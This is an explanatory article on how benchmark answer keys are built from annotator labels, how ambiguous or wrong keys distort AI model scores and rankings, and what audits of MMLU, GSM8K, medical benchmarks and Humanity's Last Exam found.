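Here p(c) is the share of items whose correct answer is c, and π₁(c, l₁) is the probability, from annotator 1's matrix, of giving label l₁ when c is correct. The results are then scaled to add up to 1. The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (Sinha, Rao and Balasubramanian, 2018) describes a faster variant that starts from the majority vote and picks a single answer for each item in every round.

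The method can overrule a majority for good reasons. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, two annotators choose category 1 and a third chooses category 2. But category 2 is four times as common, and the first two annotators mislabel 40% and 30% of category 2 items as category 1. The model therefore gives category 1 a probability of only 11%.

### How a consistent reader becomes an inaccurate one

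Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cleo label 100 items like the telescope one, and none of them makes a careless error. The wording of 60 items is clear, and all three agree on "follows" for 30 of these and "undecided" for the other 30. The remaining 40 are ambiguous. Ana and Ben always attach "with" to the verb and choose "follows", while Cleo always attaches it to the noun and chooses "undecided".

The majority vote gives "follows" for 70 items and "undecided" for 30. Counting each person's labels against those answers produces these matrices:

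| Annotator and estimated correct answer | Labels "follows" | Labels "undecided" |
|---|---|---|
| Ana or Ben, "follows" | 100% | 0% |
| Ana or Ben, "undecided" | 0% | 100% |
| Cleo, "follows" | 43% | 57% |
| Cleo, "undecided" | 0% | 100% |

The second step leaves every answer unchanged, so the algorithm stops. It estimates that Ana and Ben made no errors and that Cleo was wrong on 40 of 100 items. If two of the three had shared Cleo's reading, the algorithm would have rated the remaining annotator as inaccurate on the same sentences.

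Cleo's estimated errors then affect other items. Suppose Cleo labels a new item "undecided" and Dev, whom the model rates as 90% accurate on both labels, chooses "follows". A vote would be tied. The model starts with odds of 7/3 for "follows", based on its overall frequency, then multiplies them by 9 for Dev's label and by 4/7 for Cleo's. The result is 12 to 1, or 92%. Cleo's label lowers the probability only slightly, from 95%. If the model had also rated Cleo as 90% accurate, the two labels would have cancelled out, leaving 70%.

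The model applies the same discount even if the new item is unambiguous, because Cleo's matrix describes all items together. If the sentence is "I saw the man who had the telescope", for example, Cleo is right and Dev has made a mistake, but Cleo's label still counts for less. Cleo's "follows" labels keep their full weight, because Cleo never chose "follows" when the estimated answer was "undecided". Cleo therefore loses influence only on "undecided", the label that expresses the second reading.

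This happens because Sinha and colleagues openly assume that each question has only one correct choice. Under that assumption, either Cleo or Ana must be wrong about the telescope. The assumption made sense for patient records, because a patient has a true history even if doctors record it differently, but it makes less sense for a sentence with two meanings and no context.

The model also assumes annotators' errors are independent, which is unrealistic when several people share a reading. Suppose 25 annotators, each rated 70% accurate on both of two equally common labels, split 15 to 10. The five extra votes give the majority label odds of (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, so it enters the key with about 99% certainty despite what looks like serious disagreement.

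Passonneau and Carpenter collected up to 25 crowd labels for each of about 1,000 sentences per word. For 42 of 45 words, their model gave 80% of the keys a probability above 0.99, even though trained annotators had agreed poorly on many of the same words. Some of that certainty surely comes from having so many labels. But the model can't represent a sentence that supports two senses equally well, because it can only divide probability between single senses.

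In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated dissenters who form a stable group. They created 150 artificial annotators, put 80% in one group and 20% in another, and gave the groups different true answers on some of 500 items. Majority voting, the Dawid and Skene model and three related methods all recovered the larger group's answers well, but they became less accurate for the smaller group as the groups differed on more items. NUTMEG, which estimates a separate answer for each group, recovered most of both groups' answers. But it requires each annotator's group as an input, and people who read the telescope sentence differently may have nothing else in common to group them by.

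*Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) warns that weighting annotators to predict the majority label better could marginalise minority views more than an ordinary vote does. Current benchmarks still use such weights. *VGGSounder* (2025), a test of how AI models understand video and sound, used the Dawid and Skene model to merge its labels so that "systematically unreliable annotators are automatically down-weighted". It also gave its in-house experts a strong presumption of accuracy, equivalent to 50 earlier judgments. This combines adjudication with statistical weighting, since the experts start with a high weight that crowdworkers get only if their labels appear reliable.

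### A default nobody documented

Sometimes an aggregation rule is just a software setting. In *Same Output, Different Gold*, Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026) found such a setting in a benchmark for detecting personal information in customer-service texts. The benchmark contains 24,939 prompts in Hindi, Portuguese, Polish, Swedish, Chinese and Arabic. Annotators mark each personal detail, such as a name, phone number or address, by selecting its start and end and choosing a type.

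Two annotators, A and B, independently labelled nearly every prompt. Their disagreements were supposed to go to a third pass for adjudication, but many never did. When A and B differed and there was no third pass, the software kept A's version by default in 98.7% of cases. This affected 10.6% of all prompts and 16.5% of the Arabic ones, and no released description of the benchmark mentioned it. Where a third pass did settle a disagreement, the key matched B slightly more often than A (42.3% against 38.5%), so the key favoured A overall only because of the software's default.

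Experts had also relabelled about a tenth of the prompts from scratch. After removing duplicates, Kulshreshtha and colleagues had 2,628 prompts with both the key the company delivered and an expert key, and the two keys differed on 22% of them. The delivered key exactly matched A's labels on 83.4% of these prompts and B's on 76.1%. The expert key matched A's labels on 70.5% and B's on the same percentage.

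They then scored A's and B's labels against each key, as if the labels were the outputs of two competing systems. The score, F₁, is 100 when two sets of marked passages match exactly and 0 when they have nothing in common.

| Scored output | Delivered key | Expert key | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, all languages | 91.62 | 86.67 | −4.95 |
| B, all languages | 88.79 | 86.79 | −2.00 |
| A, Hindi | 90.29 | 82.74 | −7.55 |
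| B, Hindi | 86.32 | 84.04 | −2.28 |

The outputs are the same in both columns. Across all languages, A's lead of 2.83 points became a deficit of 0.12, effectively a tie. In Hindi, A went from 3.97 points ahead to 1.30 behind. That deficit was not statistically significant (the 95% interval ran from 4.39 behind to 1.55 ahead), so the data do not show that B is better under the expert key. The swings of 5.27 points in Hindi and 2.95 points overall were significant. Four of the six languages showed no significant swing after correction for multiple tests.

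The scored outputs came from people, so nobody knows how much an AI system's score would change. Annotator A had an advantage because the delivered key was partly a copy of A's own labels. An outside system would not have this advantage, though one trained on A's labels might well have some of it. Kulshreshtha and colleagues tried to remove the effect by using only prompts where the key copied neither annotator. A's lead vanished, but only 135 prompts remained, far too few to be conclusive.

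Most of the disputes were also narrower than the one about the telescope. Once A and B had marked the same stretch of text, they chose the same type at least 95.6% of the time. They mainly differed over where a detail begins and ends, such as whether to mark "Dr. Anna Berg" or just "Anna Berg". Both are defensible readings of an instruction to mark names, and both identify the same person. But the scoring rule gives no credit for partial overlap, so it treats the two answers as a mismatch.

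The findings also come from a single company's process, and Kulshreshtha and colleagues could not confirm that the experts' sample was random. In Swedish, A's score barely changed, apparently because the expert key happened to favour A as well. The numbers may therefore not carry over to other benchmarks, but anyone who has kept the original labels can run the same check by counting how often the key reproduces each annotator's work exactly. A key that consistently matches one annotator more often than the others suggests that the rule is not neutral.

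A second undocumented step also hid disagreement. Before release, the software merged 25 types of personal information into 17, putting national identity numbers and tax identifiers in one class. Annotators had regularly confused two of the merged types, so after the merger they appeared to agree where they had not.

### When one key is still worth having

Aggregation is still reasonable, because someone has to choose one answer. A privacy tool has to either black out "Dr." or leave it visible, and a moderator has to either remove a comment or keep it. A documented rule for making that choice is better than one annotator's unexamined label.

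When errors are common and a question has a single correct answer, aggregation also recovers that answer better than most individual annotators could. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with 1,500 yes-or-no items and 12 artificial annotators, five of them good, five mediocre and two worse than chance. The Dawid and Skene model was six to seven percentage points more accurate than majority voting. It is reasonable to assume one true label when the question is whether a product belongs in a price category. But the simulation gave every item exactly one true label, so it can't show how the model handles an item with two.

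Passonneau and Carpenter paid about $0.33 per key for crowd labels combined by the model, compared with $0.70 for labels from trained students who mostly worked alone. They judged the cheaper keys to be at least as good.

Keeping every label can make it harder to predict how people will disagree. Ivey and colleagues trained models on politeness ratings and tested how well the models predicted the spread of ratings from new annotators. Models trained on combined labels generally did better than one trained on every annotator's separate labels, and even simple voting often helped by removing noise. On offensiveness ratings, the methods did not differ significantly.

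Dataset makers can publish each annotator's labels along with the key. Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend this, preferably with the annotators kept anonymous, so that other people can apply a different rule or use soft labels instead. Privacy and contracts sometimes prevent it. Kulshreshtha and colleagues could not publish the customers' texts. Their own records did not identify the annotators, so they could show that the key favoured the "A" labels, but not whether those labels came from one person or many.

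## How the key's reading moves scores and rankings

A model loses points when it reads an ambiguous item differently from the key, even if its answer is correct on its own reading. How many it loses depends on three quantities: *a*, the rate at which the model answers correctly on the reading it takes; ρ, the share of items that are ambiguous in a way that changes the answer; and *q*, the share of those ambiguous items on which the model takes the key's reading.

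On the clear items, the model earns a(1 − ρ). On the ambiguous items, it earns a point only when it takes the key's reading and also answers correctly, which adds aρq. If graders always mark the other reading's answer wrong, the measured score is:

S = a(1 − ρ + ρq)

Suppose 15% of a test's items are ambiguous:

| Model | a | q | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 0.7 | 0.90 × 0.955 = 86.0% |
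| Y | 0.92 | 0.4 | 0.92 × 0.910 = 83.7% |

Y answers more accurately but ranks lower, because it takes the key's reading less often. With these values of a and q, Y would still rank lower if fewer items were ambiguous, as long as the share stayed above about 7%.

Whether Y is the better model depends on where the key's reading came from. If it is the reading most users would intend, choosing it is a useful skill and X deserves some credit for its higher q. If it came from one annotator's habit or a software default, q measures only how closely a model resembles that source. The score can't separate the ability to choose the key's reading from the ability to answer correctly under it, since a model with an a of 0.86 that always took the key's reading would also score 86%. Audits of individual benchmarks can estimate ρ, but finding q requires evidence of how the model read each item.

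The formula assumes that a model is equally accurate on clear and ambiguous items, and it ignores errors that happen to match the key. On a yes-or-no item whose readings call for opposite answers, a model that uses a different reading from the key's and answers incorrectly under that reading will match the key. Counting these matches would add about 0.7 points to Y's score and 0.5 to X's, which leaves the order unchanged.

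### When the effect cancels

If all models have the same q, the key multiplies every score by the same factor and the ranking does not change. If q were 0.7 for both models, X would score 86.0% and Y 87.9%.

The effect also cancels, on average, if the key's readings follow no pattern. If a coin flip had decided the key's reading of each ambiguous item, every model would have an expected q of 0.5, whatever its own habits. Scores could still differ by chance. In a test of 1,000 items with 150 ambiguous ones, two models that always took opposite readings and never made a mistake would typically finish about 1.2 points apart. A longer test would reduce that gap.

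When the key leans towards one reading and the models differ in how often they share it, a longer test measures the distorted scores more precisely but does not correct them. Adding annotators can even increase the distortion. Suppose 60% of annotators attach "with" to the verb in every ambiguous item, and two models are each right 90% of the time on their own readings. One model always attaches "with" to the verb and the other always attaches it to the noun. If a single annotator supplies each key, the models' q values are 0.6 and 0.4, and their scores differ by 2.7 points. If 101 annotators vote on each key, the key uses the verb reading nearly every time and the gap grows to about 13 points, because voting removes the variation between annotators that had partly balanced the two readings.

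### An early correction for disagreement

Toxicity classifiers were an early case of scores that looked too good. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) noted in *The Disagreement Deconvolution* that these systems scored up to 0.95 on ROC AUC, yet users complained of obvious mistakes. ROC AUC is the chance that a classifier rates a random toxic comment as more toxic than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The usual test compares the classifier with one key per comment, but Gordon and colleagues wanted to know what proportion of people would agree with its decisions.

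Raw labels can't answer that question directly, because some of them are slips. Gordon and colleagues therefore tried to estimate each annotator's "primary label", the one that person would choose most often if they labelled the item many times with care and no memory of earlier answers. Suppose an annotator departs from their primary label with probability p on a yes-or-no item. Two labels by that person then differ with probability r = 2p(1 − p), so repeated labels reveal p:

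p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

The team applied this to 1.8 million comments and about 100,000 repeated labels collected by Google's Jigsaw unit. They grouped the comments by how evenly the annotators had split, then calculated r for each group. For comments where 55% to 60% of annotators chose the same label, r was 0.291, which makes p about 0.176.

If six of ten annotators call such a comment toxic, the estimated share whose primary label is "toxic" is:

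(0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 2 × 0.176) ≈ 0.65

The correction turns a 60–40 split into roughly 65–35, because annotators' random errors make opinion look more evenly divided than it is. Gordon and colleagues then drew ten labels per comment from the corrected shares and compared the classifier's single decision with each label. For a comment with this split, even the better decision would agree with only about 65% of annotators.

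An imaginary classifier that always chose the majority label was used to estimate the best score any system could reach. It would score perfectly on the usual test, but its corrected ROC AUC was 0.73. The correction lowered a real toxicity model's ROC AUC from 0.973 to 0.726. The imaginary classifier's corrected accuracy was 63% for judging the credibility of news articles, 80% for rating adult content, and 99.7% for identifying word senses, where the correction mattered little because people mostly agreed.

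Gordon and colleagues checked the method on 2,662 cases in which an annotator had labelled the same comment at least three times, treating that person's most frequent answer as the primary label. Compared with using the raw labels, the correction brought accuracy 27% closer to its value on the primary labels and ROC AUC 36% closer, but much of the error remained.

A correction of this kind can fix the ranking of X and Y. Suppose 65% of annotators treat the key's reading as primary on every ambiguous item, and each model earns credit in proportion to the share of annotators who agree with it. Y then scores 84.7% and X 84.1%. X would lead again if more than about 73% of annotators favoured the key's reading.

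The method treats it as noise when an annotator changes their interpretation, just as it does when they make an accidental error. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that an annotator might accept either answer, in which case the system is penalised for an answer that person would have found reasonable.

### Two groups of annotators, one ranking

To test whether the choice of annotators changes a ranking, two groups must label the same items. MultiPref, a preference dataset, has two such groups. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) reports that it contains 10,461 comparisons between two replies, covering 5,323 prompts. Two experts and two crowdworkers, from a pool of 227 people, judged each comparison. The experts had graduate degrees in the relevant field. Annotators also marked each preference as clear or slight and compared the replies on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness.

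Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, ranked the six models in MultiPref once with the experts' labels and once with the crowdworkers', and the order was the same. Each group had only two people, so a split left no majority, and the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of comparisons. Jha therefore based the main result on the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these, sometimes because one group declared a tie, and named opposite winners on 9.2% (about 265 comparisons).

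MT-Bench is a set of questions for which people compared the answers of six other models. The benchmark's authors and recruited experts named opposite winners in 8.5% of 246 comparisons, and the ranking again stayed the same.

The 9.2% figure applies only to comparisons on which the two members of each pair agreed. Across all 10,461 comparisons, the share with opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how Jha resolved splits. The 2.5% comes from treating every split pair as a tie. A pair then has a winner only if both members chose it, so these must be the same 265 or so comparisons divided by a larger total. One of the five rules Jha tried, a hypothetical one, did change the ranking, moving four of the six models.

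The figure also doesn't establish that experts and crowdworkers judge differently. Suppose that on every comparison, 82% of experts and 82% of crowdworkers would prefer the same reply. Some pairs would still, by chance, consist of two people from the other 18%. When the members of each pair agreed with each other, the two pairs would pick opposite winners about 9% of the time. A second pair of experts on each comparison would show how much of Jha's figure comes from chance, but MultiPref doesn't have one. Any real difference between the groups could also come from the experts' knowledge of the subject, even if everyone read the prompt the same way.

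### Would a longer leaderboard have changed?

The ranking stayed the same partly because the reversals offset each other. Switching from expert to crowd labels changed the models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points. The gaps between neighbouring models were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points, so most models' win rates could shift somewhat without changing the ranking.

Jha used these shifts to estimate what would happen on a longer leaderboard. Two neighbouring models swap places if the difference between their shifts exceeds the gap between them. That difference had a standard deviation of 2.6 points, which gives the closest pair, 0.8 points apart, a 38% chance of swapping. Ten models spread evenly over the same range would be 2.2 points apart, and each neighbouring pair would have about a 20% chance of swapping. The chance that all nine pairs keep their order is about 14%, so the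 chance that at least one model moves is 86%. With twenty models, it is 99.97%.

Jha trusts this extrapolation because the same calculation gives a 28% chance of a ranking change for six evenly spaced models, and randomly resampling the real comparisons also changed the ranking 28% of the time. But the six real models are not evenly spaced. If the closest pair has a 38% chance of swapping, the chance of any change in the ranking must be at least 38%. The calculation gives roughly 60% for the real gaps. The two 28% figures therefore describe different situations, and their agreement does not confirm the method.

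The 0.86 is a rough illustration, partly because it assumes that the models' shifts are independent, when two versions of the same model might well move together. Still, when more models share the same range of scores, a change of annotators is more likely to reorder some of them. Many of those changes would be swaps between models ranked close together, which matter to someone choosing the top model but hardly affect the overall ranking.

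### More items or more annotators

A team with money for 1,000 labels could collect one label for each of 1,000 items, or 20 labels for each of 50 items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found in simulated studies that rankings were more stable when each document had one rating than when half as many documents had two ratings each.

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) found that the best balance between the number of items (N) and the number of labels per item (K) depends on how the team scores its systems. They built a simulator from real datasets on topics such as toxicity and chatbot safety, and used it to create two artificial models, one deliberately worse than the other. They then varied N and K and checked how reliably a test could tell the models apart.

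One of their scoring methods, accuracy, is whether a model's most common answer matches the annotators' most common answer. Another, total variation, is the distance between the two full distributions of answers. If annotators split 60–40 on the telescope item and a model's answers split 90–10 in the same order, they match on accuracy but have a total variation distance of 0.3.

The table shows how often the better model came out ahead in simulated toxicity tests with 2,500 labels:

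| Items | Labels per item | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 1 | 86% | 86% |
| 500 | 5 | 70% | 78% |
| 100 | 25 | 56% | 77% |
| 25 | 100 | 41% | 82% |
| 10 | 250 | 23% | 87% |

For accuracy, labeling more items was better than collecting more labels per item. For total variation, a few labels per item worked less well than either extreme. With many labels per item, total variation could also detect a difference using fewer labels overall than accuracy. On the toxicity data, it needed 1,000 labels, with 120 per item, while accuracy needed 2,500.

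In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for Google Research, Korn and Welty (2026) recommend using more items to match a majority vote and more raters to capture the range of opinion. They say the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, and that more than ten are often necessary.

That advice needs some caution, because 1,000 labels at 120 per comment cover only about eight comments. Eight may be enough to detect a difference built into the simulator, but a real toxicity test that short would miss most of the ways a system can fail. Pandita and colleagues tried only one way of making the artificial models err and did not check their results with newly collected labels.

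Treating each label as independent also hides the influence of individual annotators, since one strict annotator may label hundreds of items and push the keys for all of them in the same direction. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) simulated tests that tracked annotators across items and recommended that dataset makers seriously consider having more annotators respond to each item.

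The simulations measure how reliably a test detects a difference between two models, not whether the key's interpretation is fair. A test with a thousand items and one label per item can rank models precisely without identifying any ambiguous items. Twenty labels on an item can reveal disagreement, but the score won't reflect it if the team reduces the labels to a majority vote.

### Stability as a goal

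Some researchers have tried to design scores that depend less on who supplied the labels. In *STABLEVAL*, Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) define a ranking's stability by repeatedly dropping some annotators at random, ranking the systems again and comparing the new order with the original. The comparison uses Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. With six systems, swapping one pair of neighbours lowers tau from 1 to 0.87.

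Under majority voting, removing one annotator can change the key's label. STABLEVAL estimates a confusion matrix for each annotator, as Dawid and Skene's model does, but then gives each reply its expected credit instead of picking a single winning label. Suppose a reply has an estimated 70% chance of being correct, a 20% chance of being partly correct and a 10% chance of being wrong. If partly correct replies get half credit, it earns 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 points. A small change in the annotators therefore usually moves the credit slightly instead of switching it between 0 and 1.

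The measured gains in stability were small. On MT-Bench, with 65 annotators and six models, a model's rank typically varied by 0.26 places under majority voting, 0.22 under Dawid and Skene's model and 0.20 under STABLEVAL. All six models kept the same rank whether Bonagiri and colleagues used STABLEVAL or a majority vote, but the top two, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, swapped places when they counted a tie as a win. In simulations that varied the number of labels per item, STABLEVAL was no more stable than Dawid and Skene's model, which suggests that most of the benefit there came from weighting the annotators.

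On a small dataset of 39 medical summaries labelled by two annotators, ranks were less stable under STABLEVAL (varying by 0.59 places) than under majority voting (0.50). Bonagiri and colleagues warn that estimates of annotators' reliability may be unstable with so few annotators.

Like Dawid and Skene's model, STABLEVAL assumes that every item has one true answer, and the proof that its rankings become stable as items accumulate depends on this assumption. An annotator like Cleo would again look unreliable, and the ranking could be very stable because the method gives Cleo's labels less weight.

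### When a stable ranking is good evidence

If a ranking stays the same when randomly chosen annotators are removed, it probably does not depend on a few individuals. But the annotators may all share the reading that X's answers follow, in which case X would beat Y in every subset.

A ranking is stronger evidence if it stays the same under a new key, provided that key comes from people or rules likely to favour different readings. When Kulshreshtha and colleagues switched to such a key in their six-language benchmark, annotator A's overall lead disappeared. A change of key that would reorder systems with close scores can leave the order unchanged when the gaps are wide.

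The score formula gives a worst-case check on a model's lead. A model's measured score lies between a(1 − ρ) and a, depending on q. If a rival's score divided by 1 − ρ is still lower than the model's score, the key's readings can't account for the lead. With 15% of items ambiguous, X's score of 86.0% would pass this check only against models that scored below about 73%. Few leads among competing systems are that large, so in practice a team would need some evidence about q.

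None of these checks makes the individual keys reliable. In Jha's data, two sets of labels ranked the models identically but gave opposite winners in about 265 comparisons. Someone who only wants the models' order can tolerate this, but someone who uses each label separately can't assume the errors will cancel.

Jha tested one such use, which is checking whether an AI judge agrees with people. Three open-weight models, two from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, judged samples of 2,500 MultiPref comparisons. Jha presented each pair of replies in both orders and counted the comparisons on which a judge gave consistent verdicts:

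| AI judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% |

All three judges agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by about 4 to 7 points. A developer could therefore report higher "agreement with humans" for the same judge by hiring crowdworkers instead of experts. When Jha included comparisons with inconsistent verdicts, the gap shrank to 2 to 4 points, and for two of the judges it was no longer clearly different from zero. An earlier run of Qwen3.6-27B on half as many comparisons was also inconclusive.

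Jha does not know why the judges leaned this way. One untested possibility is that their developers trained them on crowdworkers' preferences. The order of the replies and the answer format had larger effects than the annotator group. Swapping the order of the two replies reversed the verdict on 24% to 45% of comparisons, depending on the judge. In a test of 500 comparisons, when only the required answer format changed, a judge agreed with its earlier verdicts 47% of the time.

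## Ambiguous items in tests of knowledge, science and coding

People expect to disagree about whether a comment is toxic, but they expect an economics exam or a bug report to have a right answer that anyone could check. Audits of such tests have still found many bad items, and auditors often report a single error rate that combines two defects. An item has a wrong key if the question has one correct answer but the test's makers recorded a different one. An item is ambiguous, like the telescope example, if it has at least two defensible answers.

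EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) includes a clear case of a wrong answer key in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. The test question is what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports an entertainment system made in China. According to the key, both fall. But the purchase adds as much to consumer spending as it subtracts from net exports, so GDP doesn't change.

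*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists an ambiguous item from BIXBench, a test of AI agents on biological data. The item asks for the "average density" of certain DNA sites. An agent could divide the total number of sites by the length of the genome, or average the densities of the individual chromosomes. Suppose a genome has two chromosomes, one with 900 sites in 90 million DNA letters and the other with 300 sites in 10 million. The first method gives 12 sites per million letters, and the second gives 20.

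Correcting the answer key fixes the trade question, but no single key can fix the density question, so someone has to reword it or accept both answers. With a wrong key, every model that answers correctly also loses a point, which doesn't happen with an ambiguous item.

### When every model rejects the key

Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder searched for wrong answer keys in MMLU by running 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on 5,406 questions. EconoTimes reports that on 69 questions all 12 models gave the same answer and it differed from the key. Yue and Vance could resolve 63 of these. The key was wrong in all 63, and the models' answer was right in 61. An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had already caught 34 of the wrong keys, and Yue and Vance found the other 29.

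At most six of the 69 questions could therefore be ambiguous. Ambiguity may still be common in MMLU, because the list includes only questions where all 12 models disagreed with the answer key. When a question has two defensible readings, the models will often split between them, which keeps the question off the list. The method also misses many wrong keys. Of 85 keys that MMLU-Redux had corrected, only 34 were contradicted by all 12 models.

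Agreement among models doesn't prove that an answer key is wrong, because models share mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared three models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions about images. When two of the models both missed a question, they picked the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% after the answers were shuffled across questions. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) describes a hand check of three suspicious items in GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. There was independent evidence of a wrong answer key for one item, another was ambiguous, and the third listed the same wrong option twice.

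Yue and Vance's much better record is probably due in part to how easy MMLU has become. Twelve strong models will rarely all miss an easy question, so when they do, the most likely explanation is an error in the answer key.

### A medical audit with the opposite mix

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested 12 models on 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks and then audited the keys of 612 of them. The auditor was itself a model, Claude Opus 5.5. It saw the question, the options and the key, chose its own answer, and then rated the key. A second reviewer had instructions to defend the key, and a flag stood only if that reviewer rejected the key as well. Of 136 initial flags, 125 stood:

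| Questions audited | Wrong or outdated key | Equally defensible alternative | Ambiguous or flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 107 that all 12 models missed | 19 | 22 | 24 |
| 445 on which the four leading models disagreed | 6 | 15 | 39 |
| 60 that all 12 models solved | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In MMLU, nearly all the unanimous disputes were due to wrong keys. Here only 25 of the 125 flags were for a wrong or outdated key, and most of those came from questions that every model had missed. Where the leading models disagreed, 54 of the 60 flags were for a defensible alternative or an unclear question. We would expect this pattern if capable models tend to miss a question together when its key is wrong, but give different answers when it has a second reading. Some items in the last column may be broken, though. One of the 107 unsolved questions refers to a figure missing from the dataset.

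Some of the disputed questions are vague rather than ambiguous. PubMedQA, one of the four benchmarks, asks whether a study's abstract supports an answer of "yes", "no" or "maybe". One item asks whether a count of ovarian follicles predicts IVF outcomes better than age and a hormone level do. The answer key lists "maybe", but all 12 models chose "yes". Nananukul and Kejriwal found several unsolved questions that depend on whether a qualified finding counts as "yes" or "maybe", which medical knowledge alone can't settle.

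Removing all 125 flagged questions raised every model's score by two to three points but changed the ranking only by separating two DeepSeek models that had been tied. Most of the rise came from the 65 questions that all 12 models had missed. Those questions lower every score by the same amount, so only the other 60, about 2% of the test, could affect the ranking.

This is good evidence that the flagged questions did not determine the ranking, but the audit covered only a fifth of the questions. No clinician reviewed the flags, so the auditor may share mistakes with the models it was checking. The top four models' scores were also too close for the test to separate them reliably, with or without the flagged questions.

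### Finding suspect items in a table of scores

When models are close to a perfect score, a few invalid items can decide much of their ranking, because the models miss so few of the valid ones. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) report that about 5% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, are invalid. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on the original set and second from the top on a revised one.

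Truong and colleagues borrowed a method from educational testing that finds suspect questions using only a table of which models got which questions right. It starts from an assumption behind most leaderboards, that a model's total score captures everything the test reveals about its ability. If that is true, and answers to different questions are otherwise independent, the chance of a correct answer must follow a formula called the Rasch model:

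P(model i answers question j correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − zⱼ))

Here θᵢ is the model's ability and zⱼ is the question's difficulty. A more able model has a better chance of answering any question correctly. Models that do well on one question should therefore tend to do well on any other, and scores on two questions should be negatively correlated only by chance.

A wrong key can break this pattern, because strong models answer correctly and lose the point while some weak models match the key by mistake. Suppose 100 models answer a sound question and a suspect one. Ten get both right, 50 get only the sound one right, 20 get only the suspect one right, and 20 get neither. The covariance is the share with both right times the share with neither, minus the product of the other two shares:

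0.10 × 0.20 − 0.50 × 0.20 = −0.08

The negative correlation means models good at the sound question tend to fail the suspect one. Truong and colleagues calculated a related correlation between each question and all the others, then asked experts to review the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark where the method worked best, the experts found flaws in 84% of those questions.

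"Flaw" here includes ambiguous wording, wrong answer keys and faulty grading. In one GSM8K item about the price of popsicles and ice cream, the grading program accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00". A separate check of the first 100 GSM8K questions found that about 30 were invalid, and grading faults accounted for 93% of these. Only about one question was ambiguous and one had a wrong answer key. The main problem was a program that couldn't recognise the same number in two formats, so a reader who saw only the 30% figure might wrongly conclude that the questions were badly written.

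The method is less good at finding ambiguous questions. If half of all models, regardless of ability, interpret a question as the answer key does, the stronger models in that half will still answer it correctly more often. The question's correlation with other questions therefore usually shrinks but stays positive, so reviewers may overlook it.

Ambiguous items stand out when more capable models tend to choose the reading that scores lower. One prompt in AIR-Bench, a safety test, uses heavy slang to ask for a scheming character who is a "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur". "Bird" is slang for a woman, so the prompt is meant to test whether a model will write a negative stereotype. A model that misses the slang writes a harmless story about an actual bird and gets a better safety score than one that understood the request.

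The method can also flag valid questions that draw on a different skill from the rest of the test. It needs a large and varied group of models, and Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 from at least ten organisations. An expert still has to read each flagged question to find out what is wrong with it.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult questions across many academic fields, designed so that the leading models of the time would fail. In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, used a literature-search agent and independent experts to audit the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. According to the summary in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. Whether the remaining 20% or so were correct could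 depend on interpretation.

Adding the 20% of questions whose answers depend on interpretation to the 30% whose answer keys conflict with published papers could overstate the number of wrong keys, because a question open to interpretation may still have a defensible key. The 30% may also include some correct keys, since published papers can contradict each other. Scale AI, which helped create the exam, later ran its own check and estimated the error rate at 18%.

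Ríos links the high error rate to how the exam's makers selected questions. A filter that keeps only questions models fail will also keep questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong keys, and models correctly answer 80% of the other 950. Discarding every question marked correct leaves 190 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 bad ones, so the share of bad questions rises from 5% to about 21%. Human review could have removed the bad questions, but according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

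Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, went through the whole exam. Outside experts judged each question, answer and worked solution, several models attempted each question eight times, and a team of internal experts made the final decision. They sorted the 2,500 items into three groups:

- 668 items that they accepted without changes
- 1,143 items that they revised and checked again
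- 689 items that they left as uncertain

The revised group includes more than items with wrong keys, because the team also corrected worked solutions, which don't affect scores, and formatting errors in the questions. Incorrect answers made up at least about 70% of the answer defects in every subject, and 97% in biology and medicine.

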